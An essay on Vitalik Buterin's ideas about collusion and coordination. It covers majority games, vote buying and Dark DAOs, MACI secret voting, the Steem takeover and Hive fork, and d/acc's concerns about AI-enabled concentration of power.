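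Suppose every dollar the blogger earns produces two dollars' worth of benefit, spread evenly over 10,000 readers. Each reader's share is a fiftieth of a cent, so a selfish reader will press the button only if it costs less than that. At that price, a rich man can open 10,000 accounts, press the button from all of them, and send the money to another account of his own. He pays at most $2 and collects $10,000.

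The scheme must therefore either neglect the readers or overpay the impostor, unless there is a way to tell them apart. The impostor could also use a single account and pay ten thousand real readers a cent each to press the button for him, for a total of about 100 dollars. Counting coins instead of accounts, as Bihu and MolochDAO did, removes any gain from opening more accounts, but it gives the most influence to whoever has the most coins. This is why Buterin thought that systems without identity end up favouring the rich.

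Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) had reached a bleaker conclusion nine months earlier. It described a "Dark DAO", a secret cartel that buys votes automatically and sends its members signals that only they can verify. It argued that votes on a blockchain "inherently degrade to plutocracy" if users can create their own keys outside a trusted environment, and that the attacks work whether or not the system checks identities. If that is right, a reliable register of real people would stop someone from voting through thousands of accounts but not from buying other people's votes.

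Buterin limited his claim to schemes that spend common money, or choose what people see, for the benefit of a scattered public. Many other systems work without identities, including competitive markets and proof of work, which he thought could withstand a single miner with up to about 23% of the computing power. Bihu and EOS show that people could exploit the schemes he had in mind, and that some did, but they are only two cases, picked because they went wrong. Later experience is consistent with his argument. In February 2026, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Vitalik Backs Anonymous Voting for Ethereum*, Buterin looked back on about ten years of attempts to reward online content, beginning with platforms such as Bihu, and proposed that groups with handpicked founding members choose the creators, which means giving up on a system that works without identities.

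### The people outside the circle

In *Coordination, Good and Bad*, Buterin began with cases where coordination is plainly good, such as a people overthrowing a dictator or countries limiting global warming together. He thought humanity was getting better at coordinating each decade, through faster communication, better norms, stronger organisations and tools like smart contracts. He also accepted that a world where everyone coordinates with everyone is much better than one where each person acts alone.

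Buterin argued that a step toward more coordination can make things worse. He pictured a map with "every man for himself" in one corner and total coordination, which he thought ideal but probably out of reach, in the opposite corner. Between them are some reasonably good places to settle and "many deep dark caves to avoid", which people fall into when some of them learn to coordinate and others do not. He gave five examples of this.

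| Who coordinates | What they do | Who is outside |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens of wartime Germany or Japan | Sacrifice themselves for their country | The victims of its aggression |
| A lobbyist and a politician | Exchange a bribe for a policy | The people the policy affects |
| A vote buyer and a voter | Exchange money for a vote | The people the result affects |
| All the sellers of a product | Raise their prices together | The customers |
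| The large miners of a blockchain | Launch a 51% attack | The other miners and the users |

The wartime example challenges the view that devotion to a group cures selfishness. A soldier who fights when he could have left it to others has overcome a free-rider problem, but his victims would have been safer if he had stayed at home.

The earlier example of two sellers and their customers fits the map well. The total was 8 when the sellers competed and 6 when they colluded. If the customers could join the bargaining, they could pay the sellers to keep prices low, and the total would return to 8. But the sellers would refuse any deal that gave them less than the 3 each they could get from their cartel, so the customers would end up with at most 2, compared with 6 when nobody coordinated. Full coordination can therefore restore the total and still leave some people much worse off than if nobody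 had coordinated.

Buterin concluded that conflicts between an individual and the group are "surprisingly easy to handle", and that the hard conflict for a designer is between a group and a broader group. On Alexander's lake, a fine of 300 dollars a month would cancel the 299 dollars that Steve gains by switching off his filter. But if the thousand owners set the fines by majority vote, 501 of them could order the other 499 to pay for every filter on the lake. Each member of the minority would pay about 601 dollars and keep about 399, while each member of the majority kept the full 1,000. This would solve the coordination failure, since everyone would be better off than on the polluted lake, where they earned nothing, but it would also start a fight among the owners over who pays for the filters.

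### The majority game

Buterin used cooperative game theory to study these fights. In this theory, a game lists how much each possible coalition could secure for itself. A division of the reward is in the core if no coalition could secure more by breaking away.

In a majority game, any coalition of more than half the players can seize a fixed reward and divide it among its members. With three players, A, B and C, and a reward of 1, any two can take everything and a player alone gets nothing. Buterin illustrated the result with four rounds in which the players' shares changed, and compared the game to many situations in politics and corporate governance.

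| Round | Who has made a deal | A's share | B's share | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody yet | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | A and B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | A and C | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | B and C | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The players start with equal shares, then A and B cut C out. C offers A two thirds, and A deserts B. B, left with nothing, offers C two thirds, and C deserts A. The table ends there, but A can then offer B two thirds, which leaves C with nothing. C can repeat its earlier offer to A, which returns the players to round 3, and the cycle can continue forever. Each change after round 3 takes two thirds from one player and gives a third to each of the others.

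No cleverer division would stop this. Call the three shares a, b and c. For a division to be in the core, each pair must already have at least the 1 that it could seize:

a + b ≥ 1, b + c ≥ 1, a + c ≥ 1.

Adding the three inequalities counts each player's share twice, so 2(a + b + c) ≥ 3 and the shares must total at least 3/2. Only 1 is available, so the core is empty.

The same holds for any larger number of players. All the players but one form a majority, so for a division to be in the core, they must already have the entire reward and the remaining player must have nothing. This applies whichever player is left out, so every player would have nothing and the reward would go to nobody. With two players, the argument fails because a majority requires both. Neither can seize anything alone, so every division is in the core.

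A fixed reward makes the problem as bad as possible, but the problem can occur without one. *On optimal partitions, individual values and cooperative games* (2015) gives an example in which any pair can secure 3/4 and all three players together can make 1. Cooperation among all three is the best outcome, yet the core is empty because satisfying every pair would take 9/8. If a pair could secure only 2/3 or less, an equal split would be in the core. Whether the core is empty depends on how much a breakaway group can take compared with what everyone can make together. *Encouraging the grand coalition in convex cooperative games* (2007) notes that a two-player game has a core exactly when the players lose nothing by joining forces, and that this stops being true with more than two players.

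### Majority games and real politics

Buterin called the instability of majority games "highly underrated" as a simple model of why politics may have no final, fully satisfactory system. He found it much more useful than the far better-known Arrow's theorem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions.

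Buterin did not defend this preference at length, but there are good reasons for it. Arrow's theorem is about combining opinions that people already hold, and it involves no bribes, deals or pool to divide. Some people avoid the theorem by asking voters to score the options instead of ranking them. A better ballot doesn't help the third player in a majority game, because the two who exclude him already know what they want. The majority game applies to any rule that lets a majority seize the pool. The two results are still related. In the cycle from round 3 onwards, two of the three players always prefer the next division to the present one, and majority voting fails Arrow's conditions because of cycles like this.

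An empty core predicts only that some group could always gain by breaking away, not that real coalitions will keep collapsing. Legislatures decide most things by majority and have large budgets to divide, yet many governing coalitions last for years. The economist Gordon Tullock pointed this out in his 1981 article *Why So Much Stability*.

One possible explanation is that players look ahead. In the table, A gives up a safe-looking half for two thirds in round 3 and has nothing in round 4, so a player who can see two moves ahead may turn C down. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had already proposed a different notion of stability that allows for such foresight. In the three-player game, it selects the divisions in which two players get half each and the third gets nothing. Nobody can break up such a pair by offering one member an equal share elsewhere, and a member who asks for more gives the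 other two a reason to unite. If players think this way, Buterin's game may stop at round 2, with C shut out for good.

A lasting clique is bleaker than endless change, in which everybody at least gets a turn. The deals Huobi allegedly made look more like a clique, since exchanges that vote for one another have good reason to keep doing so. An empty core is compatible with either outcome and doesn't help predict which to expect.

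The theory also assumes that agreements are binding, but the cycle continues only if they are not permanent. A and B must be able to rely on each other long enough to seize the reward, and A must then be free to desert B for a better offer. Political alliances often work this way, but a contract enforced by a court or a blockchain could hold a majority together.

Negotiation also takes time and effort. In *Coordination, Good and Bad*, Buterin noted that companies invited to collude may demand concessions until the talks stall, and may fear that one of the others will expose them. These frictions slow a real majority game and can also keep its victims from forming a new majority.

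The result is most useful as a warning to people who write rules. If a majority can spend an entire fund on itself, some majority will always be tempted to do so, even if none does for years. MolochDAO's founders had dealt with this by letting members leave with their share of the treasury. People with 60 of the 100 shares could therefore secure only 60% of it, and a division in proportion to shares was in the core. Most countries cannot offer their minorities a similar right to leave with their share.

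### Prices, votes and the evidence of collusion

Buterin thought that forbidding harmful acts of coordination often fails because the same act can be innocent or harmful depending on the circumstances. In his example of the three sellers, prices run from $5 to $10 when they act alone and from $8 to $13 when they form a cartel, so a price of $8.75 could occur in either case.

If every price in each range is equally likely, a seller acting alone is as likely as a seller in the cartel to charge any given price between 8 and 10 dollars. A customer who sees a price of 8.75 dollars therefore learns nothing about whether the sellers are colluding. A price above 10 would prove collusion, and a price below 8 would rule it out.

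The customer would learn more by looking at all three sellers. A seller acting alone charges at least 8 dollars two fifths of the time. If the three have unrelated costs, they will all do so about 6% of the time, whereas a cartel always does. Three high prices are therefore fair evidence of a cartel, and high prices month after month are strong evidence. But if all three buy from the same supplier, a rise in its prices would push theirs up together, and the customer would need an email or a witness to show that they had colluded. People can recognise a 51% attack without reading the miners' messages, but Buterin himself said that the difficulty is greatest in the milder cases of collusion.

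Votes raise the same problem. In Buterin's example, some people vote for the Orange Party because they like it and others because somebody paid them, and the ballots look identical. The people who write the election rules don't know whether the party is any good, but he argued that they do know an election works reasonably well when people vote as they honestly think best, and terribly when they can sell their votes.

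Vote-selling goes wrong because a vote is worth so little to the person who casts it. If a policy would cost each of a town's 10,001 voters 100 dollars, and a voter has a 1% chance of deciding the result, voting against the policy is worth 1 dollar to her. She would gain by selling her vote to a lobbyist for 2 dollars. The lobbyist can buy the 5,001 votes he needs for about 10,000 dollars, although the policy will cost the town a million. Each seller keeps the whole bribe but bears only a ten-thousandth of the damage. Buterin called this a tragedy of the commons and concluded that elections with legal vote-selling quickly collapse into rule by the rich.

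This assumes that voters care only about themselves. If a voter minds a neighbour losing a dollar as much as losing five cents herself, a 1% chance of costing her neighbours a million dollars is as bad to her as losing $500, and she would not sell her vote for two dollars. Artir's reply to Alexander is stronger here than in the lake example, because one vote can do a great deal of harm to others and she gives up only two dollars by refusing to sell it. But this holds only if she thinks her vote might matter. Once she expects most of the town to sell, her chance of deciding the result falls almost to zero, and concern for her neighbours gives her little reason to refuse. She might still refuse because she thinks selling a vote is wrong in itself. Vote-buying therefore succeeds most easily where people already believe it is common.

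### Who decides what counts as harm

Buterin used "collusion" to mean "undesired coordination" in general, which leaves open who has to find it undesirable. By his two tests, coordination is collusion if it does great harm to people outside the group and leaves the world as a whole worse off.

Harm to outsiders cannot be enough on its own to make coordination bad. The dictator in Buterin's opening example is an outsider to the group that overthrows him, and he loses everything. The remaining test is the effect on the world as a whole, and judging that means adding up gains and losses that the parties dispute. For example, most of the Ethereum community saw the 2016 hard fork as recovering stolen money. Those who refused to join it thought a majority had broken the system's central promise, and they kept the old chain running as Ethereum Classic.

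Strikes are an even harder case. Workers who agree not to work for less than a certain wage do what the sellers in Buterin's example do, at the expense of their employer and its customers. Yet many people regard unions as one of the best results of cooperation, and in 1914 the Clayton Act exempted them from American antitrust law. Supporters say the employer was already a powerful coalition and the union restored a balance. Buterin could agree, since he allowed that people may need to coordinate against a group exploiting them. But a cartel of small farmers who sell to one large supermarket would say the same, and his definition does not settle whether to believe them.

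His treatment of votes and prices contains a partial answer. A ban on vote-selling protects a procedure that people value whoever wins, so no one has to decide whether the Orange Party deserves to win. Similarly, a law against price-fixing doesn't require an official view of the right price. This works where people already agree that the participants should decide separately, as voters and competing sellers should. Wars, strikes and international agreements have no such rule to protect, and calling coordination "undesired" in those cases mostly reflects the speaker's own preferences.

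### Schneider's criticism and the third person

Nathan Schneider, who would soon edit Buterin's collected essays, thought that systems built entirely from economic incentives left no room for politics. By politics he meant roughly what the philosopher Hannah Arendt had meant, public speech about the common good. His *Cryptoeconomics as a Limitation on Governance* drew on interviews with people in thirteen blockchain projects and on his own participation in several DAOs.

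One of Schneider's cases was a dispute over whether Joe Biden had won the 2020 presidential election. People had bet $1.45 million on the question through an online prediction market, which needed an official answer. The dispute went to Kleros, a kind of court on Ethereum whose jurors put down a deposit and earn a reward if they vote with the winning side. On 20 December they found for Biden. The verdict was correct, but Schneider observed that the jurors never deliberated. They tried to guess what the other jurors would say, like the voters in SchellingCoin.

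His criticisms partly overlap with Buterin's. A blockchain can't easily identify people, so it counts coins, and the richest holders rule. Shareholders also vote by wealth, he pointed out, but a government elected by people can tax and regulate their company. A blockchain that consists of incentives "all the way down" has no comparable authority above it. Its rules also don't account for damage to outsiders, such as the climate effects of Bitcoin's energy use, unless someone finds a way to price that damage.

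He disagreed with the Ethereum designers about motives. Solidarity involves fellow-feeling and sacrifice, and he saw little room for it in a system that pays people to behave well. He wrote that "the closest cognate in the idiom of cryptoeconomics" to solidarity was coordination. Union members win better pay, he argued, because they have learned to treat one another's fate as their own. He also cited a survey by the management scholars Fabrizio Ferraro, Jeffrey Pfeffer and Robert Sutton, who found that people learn to act selfishly by studying economics and business, which suggests that a system designed for selfish users may make people more selfish.

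Schneider wanted to keep the incentives but put them under rules that people make together as equals, for example in a co-operative with one vote per member. He disclosed that he held tokens in many of the projects he discussed.

Buterin, who had given Schneider comments on the paper, replied in 2021. *Vitalik Buterin on Nathan Schneider on the limits*, a post on LessWrong, quotes the central part of his reply. With only two people, he wrote, "more coordination can only be good". Once there is a third, the wrong kind of coordination can do harm, and managing it is "the essence of 'politics'". He used "finance" in an unusual sense, to mean the patterns that appear whenever a system makes no attempt to prevent collusion. Such a system can't treat people differently, or even count them, because anyone with a position of influence can sell it to the highest bidder.

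Buterin agreed that many blockchain systems were too much like finance, but he blamed their failure to prevent collusion, whereas Schneider blamed their reliance on economics. By Buterin's reasoning, Schneider's remedy would fail unless it included some protection against collusion. A co-operative with one vote per member, for example, becomes a market in votes if members can sell them. Buterin repeated the warning in Blockhead's *Ethereum Founder Does Not Subscribe to Anonymous Society* (2024), which quoted him as saying that a system claiming not to be finance will come to resemble it, "if not something worse", unless it tries to prevent collusion.

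The mathematics of the core supports the remark about two people, but the remark is true only when their cooperation affects nobody else. Tanya and Cinque, the usual example of two people who would gain by cooperating, have robbed a bank, so their agreement to stay silent also affects the bank and its depositors. Most bargains between two people affect someone else. Extortion is also a problem for the claim, since Buterin counts it as a form of collusion, and a blackmailer who demands money from one victim can do harm with nobody else involved.

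The rest of the disagreement between Buterin and Schneider concerns solidarity, and each has a good point against the other. The solidarity of the citizens who sacrificed themselves for Germany and Japan made them more dangerous to outsiders, so solidarity cannot be the safeguard. But Buterin's theory depends on someone saying which coordination is undesired, and he had no better candidate than the sort of public argument Schneider was asking for, whose participants can also form majorities against one another. Kleros, whose juries both men had discussed, joined the debate with a post on what cryptoeconomics can and cannot do.

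### What Buterin cited

Neither *On Collusion* nor *Coordination, Good and Bad* mentions Moloch or Scott Alexander. The latter, published in 2020, opens with links to four of Buterin's earlier posts, including *On Collusion* and *Trust Models*. He also cites outside writers, including the security expert Bruce Schneier, whose book *Liars and Outliers* is about how societies make people trustworthy, and Samo Burja, who had written about how the spread of cities affects the spread of political power. The essay's game theory is standard, and most of its practical examples come from blockchains.

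Buterin was certainly reading the rationalists by then. Thirteen days after *On Collusion*, he published *On Free Speech*, which quotes both Yudkowsky and Alexander's blog by name. Since he credited them when he borrowed from them, his argument about collusion more likely came from his own work on miners and bribes.

The two arguments nevertheless share a threshold. Alexander had said that coordination can hold back a trap only while the people coordinating have more than half of the available force, which is also the point at which a majority game begins. A group strong enough to make everyone on the lake run a filter is also strong enough to make the minority pay for it. Neither man drew this connection in the writings discussed here, and there is no sign that Buterin had Alexander's condition in mind. His argument did reach Alexander's old forum, though, where the LessWrong user who posted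 the reply to Schneider found it worthwhile and expected to read it several more times.

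## Designs that prevent or undo collusion, 2019–2023

A group that could gain by colluding still has to find its members, agree on terms and keep quiet. In *Coordination, Good and Bad*, Buterin treated these difficulties as useful to designers and listed four that remain even when a blockchain's large miners can easily talk to one another.

The first barrier is moral. Buterin borrowed Bruce Schneier's idea that a lock on a door also reminds people that opening it would be wrong, and he thought decentralization had a similar effect on people tempted to attack. The second is counter-coordination, in which outsiders copy the system, leave the attackers out and carry on. The other two slow a majority's attempt to coordinate, since negotiations can stall and a company, or one of its employees, may expose the plan.

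Because of these barriers, five companies that can agree on routine matters may still fail to agree on an attack. Buterin's example was Ethereum's miners, who could easily agree to raise the gas limit, the cap on how much computation fits in a block. Nothing would happen if one of them leaked that plan. Suppose instead that an attack would earn each company $10 million if it stayed secret, but cost each $20 million if anyone exposed it. If each company thinks every other company has a 10% chance of talking, the chance that the other four all keep quiet is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so a company that joins expects to lose about $0.3 million. With only two companies, each would expect to gain $7 million.

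The protection is fragile because Buterin's argument relies on the companies not knowing one another too well, and routine cooperation lets them get acquainted. If the five have worked together for years and each puts the others' chance of talking at 5%, joining is worth about $4.4 million.

### Votes that nobody can prove

Hacking Distributed gives three reasons why vote buying usually fails in ordinary elections: it is a crime, the voter can take the money and secretly vote as she likes, and the buyer may not pay. On a blockchain, votes are usually public, so the buyer can check them, and a smart contract can pay the seller automatically. The law is also harder to enforce when the buyer and seller are anonymous or live in different countries. Hacking Distributed published working code for buying votes in CarbonVote, the poll that Ethereum's users had held over The DAO. Holders would deposit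 ether in a contract that voted "yes" with all of it and later returned it, along with their share of the bribe.

The obvious remedy is a secret ballot, but an official who counts the votes on a computer could invent the result. Buterin proposed a four-step way around this in a 2019 forum post, *Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure* (MACI).

1. Each voter registers a public key, which lets others check messages that she signs with a matching private key. She also puts down a deposit, which anyone who gets hold of her private key can take.
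2. While voting is open, she posts messages on the blockchain, encrypted so that only an operator can read them. A message contains either a vote or a replacement for her key, and she signs it with her current key.
3. The operator works through the messages in order and ignores any that the voter did not sign with her current key.
4. The operator publishes the result with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone check that the count followed the rules without seeing the votes.

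The option to change keys defeats the vote buyer. For example, a voter might take money to support the Orange Party but prefer the Green Party.

| Order | What she posts | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Replace key 1 with key 2", signed with key 1 | Makes key 2 her current key |
| 2 | A vote for Orange, signed with key 1 | Ignores it |
| 3 | A vote for Green, signed with key 2 | Counts it |

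She can show the buyer her second message and prove that it contains a vote for Orange. But even if she never sent an earlier message changing her key, she cannot prove that she didn't. The buyer therefore cannot tell an honest seller from a cheat and has no good reason to pay either. She could give the buyer her private key, but she might still replace it before the buyer did, and the buyer could steal her deposit.

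The operator can read every vote, so a corrupt operator could tell a buyer which voters had kept their bargain. PSE's *Welcome to MACI*, the guide from the Ethereum Foundation team that maintains the software, states that a dishonest operator still cannot censor votes or tamper with the process. The encrypted messages are public, and the proof has to account for all of them. Voters therefore need to trust the operator only for secrecy. One participant in the forum discussion suggested removing the operator by having voters reveal their keys after the election, but Buterin answered that a patient buyer would wait until then. He preferred to split the operator's job among several parties, using cryptography that lets them compute a result together without any one of them seeing the votes. A later proposal, *Adding anonymization to MACI*, would hide a voter's identity even from a corrupt operator,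 though resistance to collusion would still depend on the operator's honesty.

Another participant found a gap at the start of the voting period. The voter who posts the first message can prove that no key change came before it. She can vote as the buyer wants, replace her key with one that nobody holds, and collect the payment. If two more sellers then do the same with one unknown message ahead of them, that message could have cancelled only one seller's key, so the buyer can pay each of them half price and be sure of getting at least one vote. Buterin replied that voting software could change everyone's key as soon as voting opened, or that the operator could accept key changes beforehand, so that few people could be sure of going first.

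Others worried that a buyer could point a camera at the voter's screen. Buterin thought most of the benefit came from stopping attacks that need only the internet, because few people would put up with a camera and those who did could always vote from another computer. MACI also assumes that each legitimate voter controls one key. It therefore has the same identity problem as Gitcoin, because someone with a hundred registered accounts can, as Buterin put it, collude with himself.

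According to PSE, programmers wrote the first version of MACI in late 2019 and early 2020. In September 2026, *ethereum.org* still listed MACI among its tools.

### Software that buys votes anyway

Buterin admitted that his design did not stop a voter from selling her vote if her key was held in trusted hardware, a chip that keeps data secret even from its owner and can prove to outsiders which program it is running. The program can be written to create the key, never show it to the voter, and never sign a key change, so the buyer can be sure she has not sent one.

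In 2018, Hacking Distributed described vote-buying cartels built on such chips and named them Dark DAOs. Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023) built the first working prototype in *DAO Decentralization*. A voter holds her coins in a wallet that runs on trusted hardware, and she can spend them as usual. Once she sells her vote on a particular proposal, the wallet will sign that vote only as the buyer directs, a technique the researchers call key encumbrance. Selling a vote, including setting up the wallet, cost about a third of a cent in fees at October 2023 prices. The prototype worked against Snapshot, a website where DAOs hold votes and voters can normally change their choices. The researchers did not test it on MACI, but MACI protects voters by letting them change their keys, and an encumbered wallet can withhold the kind of signature a key change requires. *Liquefaction* (2024), a later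 paper on the technique, argues that Dark DAOs effectively break all established definitions of a coercion-resistant voting system.

A second, easier-to-use version splits each DAO coin into a vote, which the software auctions, and a tradable token that carries ownership and a share of the auction proceeds. Holders who don't care about votes would do better with the token than with the original coin, and they need no technical skill to buy it.

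Software like this matters most where power is widely spread. An outsider who wants half the votes needs to corrupt two holders if they each have 25%, and at least five hundred if nobody has more than 0.1%. He can make a private deal with two people, but he needs an automated market to reach five hundred. Small holders also cost less to bribe per vote, because each is less likely to decide the result, which makes them better targets for such a market.

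The buyer can cut his costs much further with a scheme similar to Buterin's P + epsilon bribe. He promises each voter a cent, plus full compensation for her loss if her vote is decisive. In the town of 10,001 voters where a policy would cost each of them 100 dollars, a voter is always a cent better off accepting than refusing. If everyone accepts, no single vote is decisive and he pays about 100 dollars in all, compared with the 10,000 he would need to buy a bare majority at 2 dollars each. He would still have to convince voters that he could pay far more if the result were close, which he could do by locking about half a million dollars in a contract.

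Checking identities doesn't solve the problem. Under quadratic voting, a holder's votes equal the square root of her coins, so one person with 256 coins has 16 votes. If she lends 4 coins to each of 63 real people and keeps 4 herself, the 64 accounts have 2 votes each, or 128 in total. The borrowers' encumbered wallets make them vote as she wants and return the coins.

One defence is to make voters prove that they have seen their whole private key, since software cannot control a key that its owner can copy elsewhere. MACI's registration rules already required something similar. Buterin suggested that a voter could split the key into two numbers, publish a value corresponding to each, and bring the numbers to an official in separate envelopes. The official opens one and checks its number against the published values. Someone who doesn't know the key has at best an even chance of passing,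 and about one chance in a thousand of passing ten times. According to Hacking Distributed, a purely online system probably could not manage this without trusted hardware of its own.

Austgen and colleagues did not think Dark DAOs were a current threat, because voting power in most DAOs was so concentrated that a buyer could go straight to a few large holders. Some buyers operate openly, and DefiLlama's *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* compares platforms that help them, such as LobbyFi.

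### Steem and Hive

If prevention fails, the victims can still try to leave together. Buterin's main example was Steem, a blockchain that ran a social network. Its users elected "witnesses" to produce the blocks. According to *SteemOps* (2021), users locked up coins to get voting power and could vote for up to 30 witnesses, and the top twenty held almost all the power. Each vote carried the user's full voting power, so a bloc with slightly more coins than everyone else could fill all twenty seats.

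On 14 February 2020, the chairman of Steemit, the company behind the network, announced that he had sold the company to Justin Sun, founder of the rival blockchain TRON. Steemit held a large stock of coins that it had mined before the public launch. According to DSHR's Blog (2020), the company had always said these coins were for recruiting users and building the community. On 24 February the witnesses adopted a soft fork that prevented those coins from being used to vote.

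On 2 March, three exchanges, Binance, Huobi and Poloniex, locked up coins carrying more than 42 million units of voting power, as The Block's *Tron takeover?* reports, and used them to help Sun vote out the witnesses. Much of that voting power came from coins that customers had deposited. Twenty new witnesses, chosen by Sun's side, reversed the soft fork. Buterin called the takeover a "de facto bribe attack", in which the bribe was the convenience of keeping coins on an exchange. He had described the danger in *On Collusion* a year earlier.

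Buterin's barriers did little to stop Sun's takeover of Steem, and he kept control of it, but they had some effect afterwards. According to The Block's *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule* (2020), by 3 March Binance and Huobi had denied taking bribes and withdrawn their votes, and several Steemit employees had resigned, including the lead blockchain developer.

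On 18 March his opponents announced a hard fork, and on 20 March they launched a new blockchain called Hive. It copied Steem's software, posts and balances, so a user with 100 coins on Steem now also had 100 on Hive. The main exception was Steemit's pre-launch coins, which FXStreet (2020) valued at about 9.25 million dollars. FXStreet reported that Hive also excluded accounts that had assigned their votes to Sun's side, some of them apparently by mistake. The excluded owners kept their coins on Steem but received none on Hive. Hive also made newly locked coins wait 30 days before they could vote, ForkLog reported. The same rule on Steem would have given its users a month to respond to the exchanges.

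Buterin wrote that the fork had largely deleted the coins used to vote for the takeover. That is accurate for Sun's own side, but less so for the exchanges. Binance and Huobi supported the fork and promised their customers one Hive coin for each Steem coin, according to The Block's *Binance, Huobi to support Steem hard fork into Hive*. The customers whose deposits had helped Sun lost nothing, which seems right because the exchanges had cast the votes, but the exchanges don't seem to have lost much either.

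MolochDAO's members could each leave on their own by ragequitting, but Hive's founders needed many others to leave with them. It helped that the dissidents already knew each other, had a single opponent and could set a date for leaving. Buterin thought that copying the software was easy and that the hardest part of a fork was usually gathering enough legitimacy.

In Sun's view, however, the collusion began on 24 February, when twenty witnesses agreed to disable coins he had just paid for. His opponents answered that he had bought them subject to the old company's promises. The same argument about who broke the rules had divided Ethereum in 2016. A fork doesn't settle that argument, but it lets each side keep a working system and lets users choose between them.

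### Making people answer for their votes

Hive's exclusions are an example of what Buterin calls "skin in the game". He wrote that if a group makes a bad decision, those who approved it must suffer more than those who tried to dissent.

A seller in the town accepts 2 dollars for her vote because she bears only a ten-thousandth of the damage. Suppose every "yes" voter had to put down 100 dollars and would lose it if the policy turned out badly. A buyer whose policy was sure to fail would then have to offer more than 100 dollars a vote, or about half a million dollars for a majority instead of 10,000.

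But somebody has to decide that the policy turned out badly, and a majority could collude over that decision as well. Voters also lose 100 dollars for wrongly approving something but nothing for wrongly blocking it, so cautious people would vote "no" to everything. A fair scheme would have to penalize bad refusals too, but it is much harder to show what would have happened if a rejected plan had gone ahead.

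Buterin's other suggestion, decision markets, avoids some of this. Traders bet on what a measure such as a company's share price would be if a proposal passed and if it failed, and the company follows the more favourable forecast. Anyone who wants to push through a bad proposal has to keep buying at the wrong price and loses money to those who bet against him. As Buterin acknowledged, somebody still has to choose the measure. Even if the market forecasts the share price accurately, the company could adopt a proposal that poisons a lake.

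Whistleblower rewards work on a different part of the problem by paying members of a collusion to betray it. In the repeated version of the two sellers' game, a cartel could last if the chance p of another round was at least one third. Suppose a seller who undercuts the other can also report the cartel for a reward R. She gets 4 + R now and 1 in every later round, so keeping the agreement pays only if

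p ≥ (1 + R)/(3 + R).

With no reward, the figure is one third, as before. A reward of 3, equal to one round of cartel profit, raises it to two thirds. Antitrust authorities use the same principle when they promise leniency to the first company that confesses, much as the prosecutor did with Tanya and Cinque.

However, a Dark DAO can deny whistleblowers the evidence they need. Its members need not know who else has joined or how large it is. In Hacking Distributed's version, each member can check that a message from the cartel is real but can also forge messages that look real to outsiders, so a leaked message would prove nothing.

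### Which tools need a blockchain

| Tool | What it depends on | Use by firms and states |
|---|---|---|
| Secret ballot | Private voting booths or an honest operator | Long established in elections |
| MACI | A public record, one key per person and an operator who keeps secrets | Possible for online votes with a reliable register |
| Fork | Open code, copyable records and users willing to move | Rare, because most assets cannot be copied |
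| Penalties for approvers | Deposits or a court, and a record of who approved what | Common, for example when directors are personally liable |
| Whistleblower rewards | An authority that pays and protects informants | Common in antitrust law |

Forking is the hardest of these designs to apply outside cryptocurrency. Hive's founders could copy every post and balance in Steem, but dissatisfied customers cannot copy a railway's tracks, nor can citizens who lose an election copy their country. Some other digital systems are easier to copy. Buterin mentioned the domain name system, the internet's directory of addresses, though dissidents would still have to persuade everyone else to use the new copy. He also listed much older methods that need no software, such as putting different functions in different places or dividing control among groups that speak different languages.

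These tools can also conflict, because a secret ballot hides who voted for what, while a penalty for approving a bad decision requires votes to be public. Hive's founders could exclude the accounts that had backed Sun only because Steem's votes were public. Under MACI, they could not have identified those accounts. In many democracies, citizens vote in secret because each of them has little to lose by selling a vote, while legislators usually vote in public so that citizens can hold them responsible. But public voting also lets a lobbyist who pays a legislator check that the legislator voted as agreed.

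## Defensive accelerationism and its two dangers, 2023–2026

MACI and forks protect the members of a system from one another, but they do much less for people harmed from outside by a new technology. By 2023 Buterin was worried about this kind of harm, above all from artificial intelligence. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) proposed speeding up technologies that protect and discouraging technologies that make attacking easier. He called the programme d/acc, a response to e/acc, or effective accelerationism, an online movement that wants all technology to advance as fast as possible. Buterin let the "d" stand for defence, decentralization, democracy or "differential", meaning that some technologies should advance faster than others.

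Buterin wanted to reduce one danger without creating another. If many companies and countries race to build powerful machines and nobody chooses the direction, one of them may cause a catastrophe. If somebody gathers enough power to stop the race, the result may be a tyranny that nobody can remove. Alexander had described the first danger in 2014 and accepted the second as a risk worth running, because he hoped his Gardener, which would hold all power, would use it well.

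### Intention without an emperor

Buterin conceded a lot to the enthusiasts. Life expectancy rose so much in the last century that the world wars look like brief interruptions on the charts, and he thought that even a ten-year delay to technology in general would do great harm. His main exception was climate change. He also drew his argument about coordination from the history of environmental repair. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed, through the Montreal Protocol and other treaties, to phase out the chemicals that damaged it. Solar panels became cheap after decades of public concern led engineers to work on them and governments and companies to fund the research. He credited "intentional action", coordinated through public discussion, rather than an inexorable "techno-capital machine". He wrote that following the formula "maximize profit" will not automatically lead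 in good directions.

Buterin's examples work in different ways. The Montreal Protocol restricts trade with countries that stay outside it, so it has some of the enforcement that Alexander thought necessary. Solar panels need no enforcement once they are cheap, because a household that buys them saves money whatever its neighbours do. Buterin's programme aims mostly at successes like solar panels.

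The other danger is that a regime with a robot army and good enough surveillance might last forever. *My techno-optimism* discusses it in a section named after a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away". However despotic an old empire was, its ruler could not watch everyone and had to work through officials who diluted his orders, so his opponents could always regroup somewhere distant. Buterin feared that AI would leave them nowhere to do this. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, served more than 100 million customers with about 500 employees, and he thought that similar tools could let 500 people, or a board of five, control a whole country. Rulers have also needed soldiers who will obey them, and robot armies would remove that check.

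Alexander had similarly argued that physical limits restrain competition until technology removes them. Distance and limited attention are physical limits on a ruler. Buterin did not draw this comparison. He also admitted that the emperor's distance left local strongmen free to steal and oppress.

Buterin published the essay ten days after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board existed partly to stop the company from doing something catastrophic for profit. It gave few reasons for its decision, most of the staff threatened to quit, and Altman returned within days. Buterin saw this as an example of a wider problem, that too many plans to save the world give "a small group of people extreme and opaque power" in the hope that they will use it wisely.

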